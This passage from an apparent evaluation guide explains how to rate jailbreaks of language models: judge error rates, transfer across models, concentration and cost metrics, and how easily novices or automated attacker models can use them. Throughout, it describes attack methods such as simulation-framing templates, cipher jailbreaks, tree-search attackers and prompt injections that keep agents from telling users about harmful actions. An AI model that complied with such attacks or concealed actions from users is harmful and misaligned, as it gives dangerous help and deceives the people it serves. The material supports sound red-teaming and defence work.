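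To check the automated judges, FAR.AI's testers labelled 600 answers by hand. After a second look at the disagreements, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of real successes and passed 2.3% of failures. With the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 90% would measure

0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 = 0.69

At 69%, the jailbreak would fall short of the bar. Its true success rate would have to be about 98% for the measured rate to reach 75%. In biology, where the judges missed a third of the successes and counted no failures as successes, even a jailbreak that succeeded on every task would have a measured rate of only 67%.

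That can't be quite right, because the expert pool had earlier produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. The miss rate evidently varies between jailbreaks. It also depends on how the team chose the answers to label. For the two weaker models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team picked roughly equal numbers of answers that the judges had passed and failed. A strong jailbreak produces mostly passes, so there are fewer failed answers that might be real successes.

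The same labels support a different correction. On those two models, 188 of the 194 answers that the judges passed were real successes (97%), and so were 58 of the 206 that they failed (28%). If those shares held for a jailbreak with a measured rate of 75%, its true rate would be about 80%, not 98%. The true rate is probably between these two figures. Someone rating one finding can avoid the problem by reading the answers that the judges failed. A jailbreak that reaches the bar when tested on 72 requests has at most 18 of them.

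### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) covers a wider range of harm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues used 24 requests for each of eleven hazard categories. These included hate, privacy, self-harm and violent crime, which FAR.AI left out. They sent the 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first plain and then inside jailbreaks, and compared the shares of unsafe answers. They ran twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because their judge couldn't handle the other one properly.

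Each answer gets two scores, both from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" is how far the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is how much it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either makes the answer a violation. An answer that endorses a crime but contains nothing useful can therefore count against the model, whereas it would probably fail FAR.AI's checklist. The enablement score is more relevant for rating a jailbreak.

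Overall, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The increase was largest where the models had been safest, with violent crimes rising from 1.6% to 16.7% and indiscriminate weapons from 3.7% to 17.9%. Sexual content fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. With the jailbreaks, the rates for all eleven categories were between 14.8% and 22.7%, so the differences between hazards largely evened out. In FAR.AI's tests, they did not even out for Grok and Gemini, possibly because those services apply extra filters to some domains.

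Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. They also suggest that the judge may have misread some disguised answers.

The published results don't show how many harmful tasks any single jailbreak unlocks, because each category's figure combines all the attacks and models. A rate of 18% in every category could come from two jailbreaks that work on every task and model, or from many that each work on only a few. Someone testing a single jailbreak outside FAR.AI's five domains can still use the hazard list and the two-part scoring.

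A judge's error rates on one set of answers can't safely be used to correct its results on another. On a calibration set of 859 human-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe answers. If it had flagged safe answers that often in the main test, every model would have had a measured violation rate of at least 37.9%, but the average under attack was 18.7%. The calibration answers were probably harder to judge, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals.

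### X and Y on 72 requests per domain

Suppose the tester runs Findings X and Y on M1 with 72 requests in each domain. X succeeds on 65 of the 72 requests in each domain, which gives an interval of 81% to 95% for its success rate. The whole interval is above the 75% bar, so X clears it in all five domains. On a challenge like OpenAI's, with five questions from one domain, X would succeed on all five about 59% of the time.

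Y succeeds on 58 requests in D1 and 58 in D2, and on far fewer elsewhere. Its confidence interval in each of these two domains is 70% to 88%, so the tester can't yet say whether Y is universal in two domains or in none. If the success rate stayed at 80%, settling the question would take about 290 requests per domain. Reading the 14 failed answers in D1 is much quicker. If four of them contain real help and all 58 passes hold up, Y has 62 successes in D1, which just exceeds the threshold.

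## Measuring how far the failure carries to other models

A jailbreak reported on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. If it does, one vendor's fix protects very little. Testers can check this in three ways, and the same jailbreak can appear to affect many models in one test and few in another.

### Three tests of transfer

The quickest test is to paste the same jailbreak text into other models, which measures how well an attacker could do with almost no extra work. The tester should keep the requests, the number of tries and the judge the same throughout, because changing any of them could alter the results even if the models are equally vulnerable. A few failed requests are only weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work on a new model. If ten requests all fail, its true success rate there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If 72 all fail, the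 limit drops to about 4%.

The tester can also adapt the technique by giving someone who understands the idea behind the jailbreak a fixed number of hours to build a working version for each of the other models. The result depends on that person's skill and time, so the tester should report both. Suppose a second expert spends eight hours per model on the idea behind Finding X and produces working templates for M2 and M3, but not for M4 or M5. X's text works well on one model, but its technique works on at least three. The vendor of M3 has a vulnerability to fix even though the original text never worked on that model.

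When a vendor replaces a model, the tester can run the old jailbreak on the successor. If it still works, anyone who saved the text can keep using it. If it fails, the vendor may have repaired the weakness or only changed the model enough to break that particular text. Adapting the technique to the new model helps the tester determine which happened.

The word "transfer" can be confusing here. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses it for a jailbreak that carries over from one request to another on the same model, which is task breadth.

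### Rate, ratio and concentration

Xu and colleagues, whose survey supplied the stability score, define three measures of transfer. The transfer rate, η, comes from making N prompts with one model as the source and running them on another model, the target:

η = successes on the target / N

The transfer ratio, γ, compares this with α, the success rate on the source:

γ = η / α

Finding X succeeds 90% of the time on M1, its source model, and 10% on M2, so its transfer rate to M2 is 10% and its ratio of target to source success is 0.11. Finding Y averages 40% on every model, so its ratio is 1 for any pair. The ratio is misleading without the transfer rate. For example, a jailbreak that works 2% of the time on its source model and 6% on a target has a ratio of 3, although it nearly always fails on both.

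The third measure is a concentration index, which Xu and colleagues adapted from one that economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The tester takes the jailbreak's success rates on all N models, α₁ to α_N, works out each model's share of the total, then squares the shares and adds them up:

C = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

X's average success rates on the five models are 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% and 0%. These add up to 100%, so the shares are 0.9, 0.1 and three zeros. The index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally affected models that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for X. Y has a share of 0.2 on each model, so its index is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, and the equivalent number of models is five.

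The index measures only how evenly success is spread. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time on all five models also has five equal shares, so it scores 0.20, the same as Y. Models on which the jailbreak fails add nothing to the sum. If the tester tried X on another 95 models and it failed on all of them, X's average success rate would drop from 20% to 1%, but its index would stay at 0.82. The lowest possible score is 1/N, so scores from panels of different sizes aren't comparable. A score of 0.20 is the broadest possible result on a panel of five models, but on a panel of ten it is equivalent to equal success on only half the models.

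Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. In a separate experiment, they made prompts on four source models and ran them on three different targets. The table gives the results for five of the attacks.

| Kind of attack | Average success, ten models | Concentration index | Transfer rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversation | 61% | 0.11 | 31% | 0.62 |
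| Optimised using the model's internal signals | 58% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.46 |
| Mutated templates | 52% | 0.14 | 8% | 0.31 |
| Human-designed strategy | 26% | 0.15 | 11% | 2.62 |
| Scrambled text | 18% | 0.16 | 4% | 0.42 |

The index barely separates the 13 attacks, which all score between 0.11 and 0.16, equivalent to between six and nine of the ten models. The optimised attack and the scrambled-text attack both score 0.16, though the optimised attack succeeds three times as often. Its average success rate is 58%, but no model is close to that figure. The rate is above 90% on six models, 5% on one and zero on three.

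The first two columns of figures mostly show how well a technique works, since many of the attacks build or refine their prompts separately for each model, while the last two show how well fixed prompts work. The mutated-template technique succeeds 52% of the time on average, but its finished prompts succeed only 8% of the time on other models. The two experiments used different target models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, someone who saw only the 52% would probably overestimate how well any one of those prompts works on other models.

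The ratio of 2.62 looks high next to a transfer rate of 11%. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts made against a well-defended source can fail there and still work on a weaker target. Averaging probably exaggerates the effect, because one source model on which an attack hardly works can push the average ratio above 1. In the ten-model results, this attack succeeded on 2.5% of requests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on 15.5% to 49.5% on the other three source models. If 11.4% of its prompts had transferred from every source, the ratio would be 4.6 from Claude and below 0.75 from each of the others. These ratios would average about 1.5, whereas dividing the average transfer rate by the average source rate would give 0.44.

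### What happened when people tried attacks elsewhere

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) first showed that computer-generated jailbreaks could transfer between chat models. Its method uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that strings made on open models also worked on closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies have long since replaced those models.

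Image attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 40 open models that accept both images and text, adjusting an image's pixels until the model answered harmful requests. This always worked on the model under attack but almost never on another, even when they optimised one image against eight models at once. They got partial transfer only between nearly identical models. When two models started out identical and one had some extra training data, a score for harmful help rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the model that wasn't attacked, compared with 87.5% on the one that was.

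Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since overcome that failure too. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, they optimised images against a single open model, and the images also worked on other models. This was partly because they rotated, scaled and moved the image during the search, so that the attack couldn't depend on fragile details. Raters can therefore no longer assume that an image jailbreak affects few models.

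The largest tests of transfer come from public contests. In one held in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents based on 22 models to break their rules, by chatting with the agents or planting instructions in their data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too, and that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses.

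*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and usually also keep the agent from mentioning it in its final message to the user. The organisers then selected 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks and reran them on 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

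Attacks transferred far better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of reruns on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testers should therefore expect a jailbreak found on a well-defended model to work on weaker ones, but they should test a jailbreak found on a weak model against a strong one before calling it broad.

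These transfer rates are probably higher than a typical attack would achieve. The organisers reran only successful attacks, while Xu and colleagues count every prompt an attack produces. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so some attacks may have been refined against several models before the rerun. The 44 attacks from Opus are also a small sample, and a few skilled people made a large share of all the successful attacks.

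Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally broken, though at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works on 50% of reruns on its original model and 44% on another has a transfer ratio of 0.88, but someone who assumed it always worked on the original model would report 0.44. The tester should therefore rerun the attack on the original model in the same batch as the other models.

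Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks from the same contest whose wording was nearly identical. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one person using a single template that presents the conversation as a simulation. They succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Under the rule of merging reports that one fix would stop, they would probably count as one very broad finding. Gray Swan, which organised the contest, has kept repeating it with new models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

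### Old jailbreaks on new models

A new version of a model often stops most of the attacks made for the old one. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used a program to evolve hundreds of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Gemma, Google's open model family, and replayed them on the other three. Between 12% and 34% of the attacks elicited harmful help from the generation they were evolved against, compared with between 1.4% and 7.9% on other generations. Attacks made for Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, a transfer ratio of 0.07.

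Mitra's first version of the paper found much more transfer because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal. Many of those answers contained nothing harmful, and counting them inflated the rates by a factor of 6 to 16 on other models, compared with 2 to 3 on the original model. A loose judge can therefore make a jailbreak appear to transfer when the new model is only discussing the subject harmlessly. The corrected figures still depend on a small judge model. Of the 46 answers it labeled harmful, a larger judge model also labeled 34 harmful.

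A new model isn't necessarily safer because old attacks fail on it. Attacks made for other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, so a tester who only replayed them would have thought it well protected. When Mitra's program evolved new attacks against Gemma 3, 33.7% succeeded, more than on any other generation. The program ran only three times per model, too few for statistical significance, but Gemma 3 had the highest attack success rate each time.

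By contrast, the public jailbreak that someone made for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When FAR.AI's testers ran it on V4-Pro in May 2026, it succeeded on every harmful request they tried, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The same kinds of requests had all failed without a jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* reports that the jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort and needed only the ordinary message box. The testers' own two attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time, but took 45 and 150 minutes and needed more control over the model's input. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

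FAR.AI gives no success rate for the jailbreak on V3.2, but the rate on V4-Pro is 100%, so the transfer ratio can't be below 1. DeepSeek also releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so it can't fix the vulnerability in copies that people have already downloaded.

The Gemma and DeepSeek results are compatible. Mitra measured the average of hundreds of machine-made attacks, many of which were weak even on their original model. FAR.AI tested one jailbreak that people had already found good enough to share. The average attack may rarely work on a new release even if the strongest ones often do, so the tester should try the particular jailbreak on the new model rather than rely on a general rate.

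### Why the same attack works on different models

Gupta and colleagues argue that whether an attack transfers to other models depends on what the attacker changes. All language models receive text in the same form. An image must first be turned into numbers by another component before the language part of the model receives it, and each model arranges its internal numbers differently.

They prove the point for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network has a rotated version of the same representation and compensates in its weights, so that its output is identical for every input. If the attacker changes x, both outputs change by the same amount, and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal representation, the first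 output moves by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation, the typical size of the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

√(2 / πH)

where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and the change is as likely to push the output in the wrong direction as in the right one.

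Real models don't compute identical functions, so text attacks can fail to transfer too. When Gupta and colleagues made text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A shared input makes transfer possible, but other factors must determine which models an attack works on.

Jailbreaks may transfer between models partly because the models have similar internal representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open models from three families. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average harmfulness of its ten answers. They measured the similarity of two models by checking, across 10,000 harmless requests, how often both placed the same requests close together internally. The more similar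 two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer.

This result is about prediction. It doesn't give the share of jailbreaks that carry over, and it can't show on its own that similarity causes transfer. To test that, the researchers took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. Jailbreaks made on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied, even though the imitator's training included none of that model's responses to harmful requests. This is the best evidence so far that similarity itself increases transfer.

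Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, give reason to doubt that shared training data is enough to explain the similarity, although companies' use of much the same data is a common explanation. They took 25 sets of training data and, for each, three small models that differed only in the random choices at the start of pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Then they ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared which prompts worked.

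| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts' success rates | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A jailbreak counts as "reliable" if the model fails to refuse at least nine times out of ten. Models that shared a pretraining run were nearly interchangeable, but models trained on the same data in separate runs were barely more alike than models trained on different data. When two models came from separate runs on the same data, the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one was also the best on the other only 27% of the time.

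Strong jailbreaks still mostly transferred to other models, although their ranking changed. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model trained separately on the same data, and about 8% less often on one trained on different data. But the models were tiny by current standards, with at most a billion parameters, and the judge counted many refusals as successes, so the pattern may not hold for the models people use.

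Other results fit the idea that a shared pretraining run matters more than a shared brand. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that models merged from the same pretrained base share jailbreak weaknesses. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks made on one Qwen model worked 36% to 57% of the time on five other Qwen models and 24% to 50% of the time on four Llama models. These ranges overlap so much that a tester could infer little from a model's family, and the paper warns that the results don't show family similarity to be the cause.

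A tester who has time for only one or two extra models should probably pick a well-defended one built on a different base model. Success there would suggest that the jailbreak works widely, while success on a close relative of the original model would be weaker evidence because it was likely anyway.

### Which models to count

A claim that a jailbreak works on 40% of models depends on which models the tester tried. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, the chance that one attempt succeeded ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On a panel of models like Nemotron, nearly every jailbreak will seem to transfer. FAR.AI found two of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cheap to break, and a panel of those two would give the same result. The tester should choose the models before seeing any results, include current models from several vendors,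 and report failures as well as successes.

The tester also has to decide whether two models from one vendor count separately. X averages 20% over the five models. If the tester first averages M1 and M2 into one figure of 50% for their vendor, X averages 12.5% over the four vendors, while Y stays at 40% either way.

In practice the choice may matter less than it does for X. The ten models in the survey by Xu and colleagues come from seven vendors, and three are Qwen models from Alibaba. Recalculating all 13 averages by vendor changes each by at most four percentage points. One reason is that models from the same vendor don't always fail together. The optimised attack succeeded on 96% and 95% of requests to two of the Qwen models, but on none to the third.

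Grouping models by pretrained base therefore makes more sense than grouping them by company. M1 and M2 are close to being one target if they are versions of the same base model with the same filters, but they are two targets if the vendor trained them separately. The number of vendors is still worth reporting alongside the number of models, because each vendor has to make its own repair and a scoring scheme may weight vendors separately.

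Another option is to weight each model by its share of users. The weighted success rate is

Σ wᵢαᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of users on model i and αᵢ is the jailbreak's success rate there. The user shares in this example are as invented as the findings.

| | Share of users | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| M2 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| M3 | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| M4 | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| M5 | 4% | 0% | 40% |
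| **Average by model** | | 20% | 40% |
| **Average by vendor** | | 12.5% | 40% |
| **Weighted by users** | | 56% | 40% |

Weighting by users makes X the broader finding, because M1 has most of the users. That would make sense for a prompt injection, whose likely victims are the users, but an attacker with a jailbreak can switch products. Someone who wants help with a weapon will open an account with M5 if the jailbreak works there, however few customers M5 has. User numbers also leave out people who run open models on their own computers, because nobody can count them. A list of models with the success rate on each is more useful for rating jailbreaks. A rater who needs one number can count the models on which the jailbreak's success rate exceeds a fixed threshold.

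### One report, eight services

In April 2025, two jailbreaks seemed to affect most of the industry. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described them in a public warning, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211). The first jailbreak affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. Each jailbreak worked on all of its listed services with nearly identical wording, which CERT took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

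This is about as broad as a finding can be by the test of identical text. But the warning contains no success rates, so nobody can calculate a transfer rate or a concentration index from it. It also lists only the services where the jailbreaks worked, so the same list of eight could reflect complete transfer if eight services were tested, or 40% if twenty were. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so ChatGPT and Copilot may be closer to one target than two.

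The vendors' entries do little to settle how many are affected. CERT recorded the status of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as "Unknown", with no statement from any of them, although it wrote elsewhere in the warning that various vendors had responded and changed their services. It listed DeepSeek both among the services affected by the first jailbreak and as "Not Affected" by it. In its statement, DeepSeek argued that the supposed internal details the model had revealed were made up, and that the report described "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. It didn't deny that the jailbreak worked. A rater who relied on the status column would therefore count one vendor fewer because of a disagreement about definitions.

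CERT rated both jailbreaks as low severity on their own but warned that an attack was more likely because they were systemic. Someone rating the report today would need to rerun the jailbreaks on a fixed list of current models, using the same requests and judge for each, before deciding how much the eight systems it names should add to the score.

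## Finding out who could use it

A jailbreak that works on eight services is still a limited threat if only a few specialists can use it. To find out who could use it, the tester has to work out what a user needs and then, ideally, watch some people try.

### What a user needs

Accessibility has at least five parts, which the tester can record separately.

| Requirement | What to record |
|---|---|
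| Skill with language models | Whether the user must write or adapt the prompt, or only paste it |
| Expertise in the harmful field | Whether the user can ask the right question and spot a wrong answer |
| Money | Model fees, subscriptions and hardware |
| Time | Hours of work before the first usable answer |
| Access | Free chat, paid programming interface, control of the system prompt, or the model's weights |

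A free chat window accepts only the user's own messages. A paid interface often also lets the customer write the system prompt and supply invented earlier turns of the conversation, and some of the components that Timm and colleagues combined rely on these abilities. Someone with a model's weights has the most freedom. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, such a person can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

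### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

A jailbreak can be very hard to find but trivial to use, so the two difficulties need separate ratings. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described mixes them. AISI's expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in the 10-minute test, but had to develop a new jailbreak in the 7-hour test. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice who had the finished text might need only a few minutes to use it.

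If D is the time it takes to find a jailbreak, r is the time it takes to use it and n people share it, the average time per user is

D / n + r

Finding X took 40 hours to discover. If 1,000 people had the text, that would come to 2.4 minutes each.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on the filters around a model, takes programming skill and many queries to run, but afterwards a user only has to paste one of the short texts it produces in front of a question. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it once against Anthropic's classifiers and got 135 such texts. With these, 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests got past the filter, depending on the model. Reuse isn't always this easy. Of the 28 jailbreaks the researchers tested, 19 use ciphers, so the user has to encode each question and decode the answer.

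Most people probably couldn't find a complicated jailbreak themselves. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that the jailbreaks in real conversations are not much more complex than normal chat, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. But a complicated jailbreak is no harder to use than a simple one if the user only has to copy the text.

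### Testing with people

In an early user study, *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers counted them as novices and the rest as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made four groups of 23. Everyone had unlimited tries and could stop at any time.

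Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and all of these requests failed. The experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often. Many novices succeeded too, some with a framing that the researchers hadn't seen before. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The task also suited novices, since anyone can judge whether a fake news story is believable. Because there was no time limit, the success rates don't show how quickly a novice could succeed.

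*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) instead gave twenty people a fixed 45 minutes each to draw harmful behaviour out of a language model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, or about one success for every 17 minutes of a participant's time. Participants scored effort the highest of six workload ratings.

People may not need an unusual technique to exploit a vulnerability. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a red-teaming challenge with nine tasks, in which the most popular technique was to present the request in a harmless context. At least 36 people used it, and it was the only technique that worked at least once on every task.

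In all three studies, participants succeeded by getting the model to produce the forbidden text. An attacker also needs the text to be correct. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored finished answers. In that study, 57 biology novices worked on difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with models. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

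In the same study, 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure may overstate how easily novices can do so. It comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The tasks were also benchmark questions, which safeguards may let through more readily than openly harmful requests.

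Success on paper may not carry over to a laboratory. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to models helped novices grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts. But those who used the models more did no better, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. In AISI's own laboratory studies, by contrast, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. So it's unclear how far persistence can make up for a lack of expertise.

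To test a single finding, the tester should recruit people with both kinds of skill, only one, or neither. Some should get the finished jailbreak and others only the goal, to measure reuse and discovery separately. Everyone should have the same hours, tools, model version and rules about searching the web. The task should be a harmless stand-in of similar difficulty, and a specialist should score the completed work. The tester should also count the people who give up. Small groups leave a lot of doubt. If all 20 novices in a group fail, the true success rate among people like them could still be as high as 14%.

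### Letting an AI model do the work

A novice can also hand the job to another AI model. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a written instruction to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations. They argue that this takes no technical expertise, and report a success rate of 97.14%. This means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced a response with the maximum harm score. By target, the share ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. It also varied by attacker. DeepSeek-R1 drew a maximum-score response from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%.

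Better-defended models can still be jailbroken occasionally. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker was an open model without refusals, and no human expert was involved. The most successful method was a tree search, in which the attacker writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. It worked on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1, though the attacker for Fable 5.1 was a newer model. On both Fable models, about half of the successes came at the first step. Fixed templates that disguise the request worked at most 0.2% of the time on the two models where Franco tried them.

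Each of Franco's successful prompts applies to a single request, so none is a template that someone could post and reuse. But a person with the attacking software doesn't need a template, because the software writes a new prompt for each request. The tester should therefore rate such software as a technique and ask how hard it is to install and run.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, automated two other tasks that a novice might struggle with. The first is choosing among the many known jailbreaks. Their program tries one on each request and gradually favours those that work. Trying every combination of 70 jailbreaks and about 9,000 practice requests would take more than 630,000 queries, while this method needs about 9,000. It reached average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open-weight models. The second task is phrasing requests as an expert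 would. A language model rewrote simple requests in technical language, which raised success rates by up to 26% on average.

The "average Jane" in this study is a program, and no human novices took part. Thousands of harmful practice requests would also probably get an account banned on a hosted service, though nobody would notice them on a private computer. Still, the results suggest that a novice can get help with the question, although checking the answer is a separate problem.

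### What FAR.AI's dollar figures measure

Timm and colleagues measure the difficulty of finding a jailbreak in dollars. Their headline figures, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the amount they spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 and 18 jailbreaks respectively, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok in cyber alone.

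An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimate the cost of a search that stops at the first success. This attacker takes candidates in random order, screens each on 8 requests and tests the survivors on 103. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

where c is the average price of an attempt and s is the share of candidates that pass the screen. V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so V / W is how many the attacker has to go through. R is a correction for near-duplicates, based on how many components the successful jailbreaks share.

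If n equally strong jailbreaks all overlap with one another by a fraction ρ, the correction simplifies to

R = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

R is 1 for ten completely different jailbreaks, 2.8 for ten that overlap by 0.2, and 10 for ten identical ones. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen and 10 out of 1,000 work. The attacker then averages 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through about 100 candidates, which costs $35. If the ten that work overlap by 0.2, the estimate is 2.8 times as high, or $98.

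This correction is debatable. Someone who draws at random from the pool is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten different jailbreaks, so duplication doesn't lengthen the search. It matters more for an attacker with different tools, who may lack the one idea that all ten near-copies share.

With the correction, the estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found nothing. The estimate for Grok in cyber rises from $24 to $206, partly because it now includes the cost of confirming that the jailbreak is reliable. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the dollar amounts depend heavily on the method.

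The search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, because if a pool this size contained three working jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the expected cost of the search, though a lucky attacker could pay much less.

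The bound also seems too high for an attacker who screens candidates. If almost every candidate fails the screen, the attacker makes about 8 attempts on each instead of 103, which would reduce the bound to roughly $1,100. But Timm and colleagues give about $14,200 with or without the screen. Even $1,100 is more than any of the corrected estimates for Grok and Gemini, so the two stronger models would still cost more to attack. The gap would be much smaller than the hundredfold one in the headlines.

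The figures include model fees but not wages, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took a team of researchers to build. They exclude adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, because running these across the whole test would have cost too much. They are also based on random search. On Grok, the expert's candidates were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones, so an expert would need to try far fewer.

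The largest omission is that jailbreaks can be copied. Once someone has spent $58 or $14,200 finding a jailbreak and shared it, the next person pays almost nothing. The dollar figures therefore belong in the rating for finding a jailbreak, not the rating for reusing one.

### When jailbroken answers are worse

A user can get past the safeguards and still receive a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without asking anything dangerous. They took maths problems and multiple-choice biosecurity questions with known answers, made models refuse them, and then jailbroke the models. The jailbreak tax is

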